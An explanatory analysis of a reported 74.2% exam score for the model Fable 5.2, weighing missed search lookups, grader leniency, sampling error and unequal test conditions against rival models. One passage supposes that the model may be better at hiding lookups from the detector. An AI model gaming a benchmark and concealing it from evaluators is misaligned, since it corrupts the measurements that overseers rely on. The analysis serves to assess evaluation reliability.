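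According to the same summary, Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for lookups much as it had checked Opus 4.6, with a blocklist and a review of every transcript. If Anthropic did the same for Fable 5.2, undetected lookups probably don't explain its 8.6-point lead over Fable 5.1. They would have to account for about 215 extra correct answers, and an improved detector found only three missed cases for Opus 4.6. That comparison is reassuring but not conclusive, because Fable 5.2 may be better at hiding lookups than Opus 4.6 was.

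Opus 4.6 graded Mythos Preview's answers. If a grader accepted 5% of wrong answers and never rejected a right one, a reported score of 74.2% would mean a true score of about 72.8%. An error of that size matters little unless the grader accepts wrong answers more often from one company's models than from another's.

If Anthropic ran all 2,500 questions once, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way. The leads over Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the latter 17 points, are both well outside it. The bigger concern with the Astra comparison is that the test conditions may have differed. Anthropic says in the 5.1 card that it generally takes other developers' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so Astra may have had different search tools, a different budget or a different list of blocked sites.

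The exam leaves out most of what researchers do, such as choosing a question and deciding whether an answer is good enough to act on. In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2 on work done by Epoch's staff, and the model didn't meet the standard for an employee. The 74.2% score is good evidence that Fable 5.2 answers difficult exam questions better than Fable 5.1, but weaker evidence that it beats GPT-6 Astra by 17 points. The score doesn't support a claim that the model reasons like an expert in every discipline.
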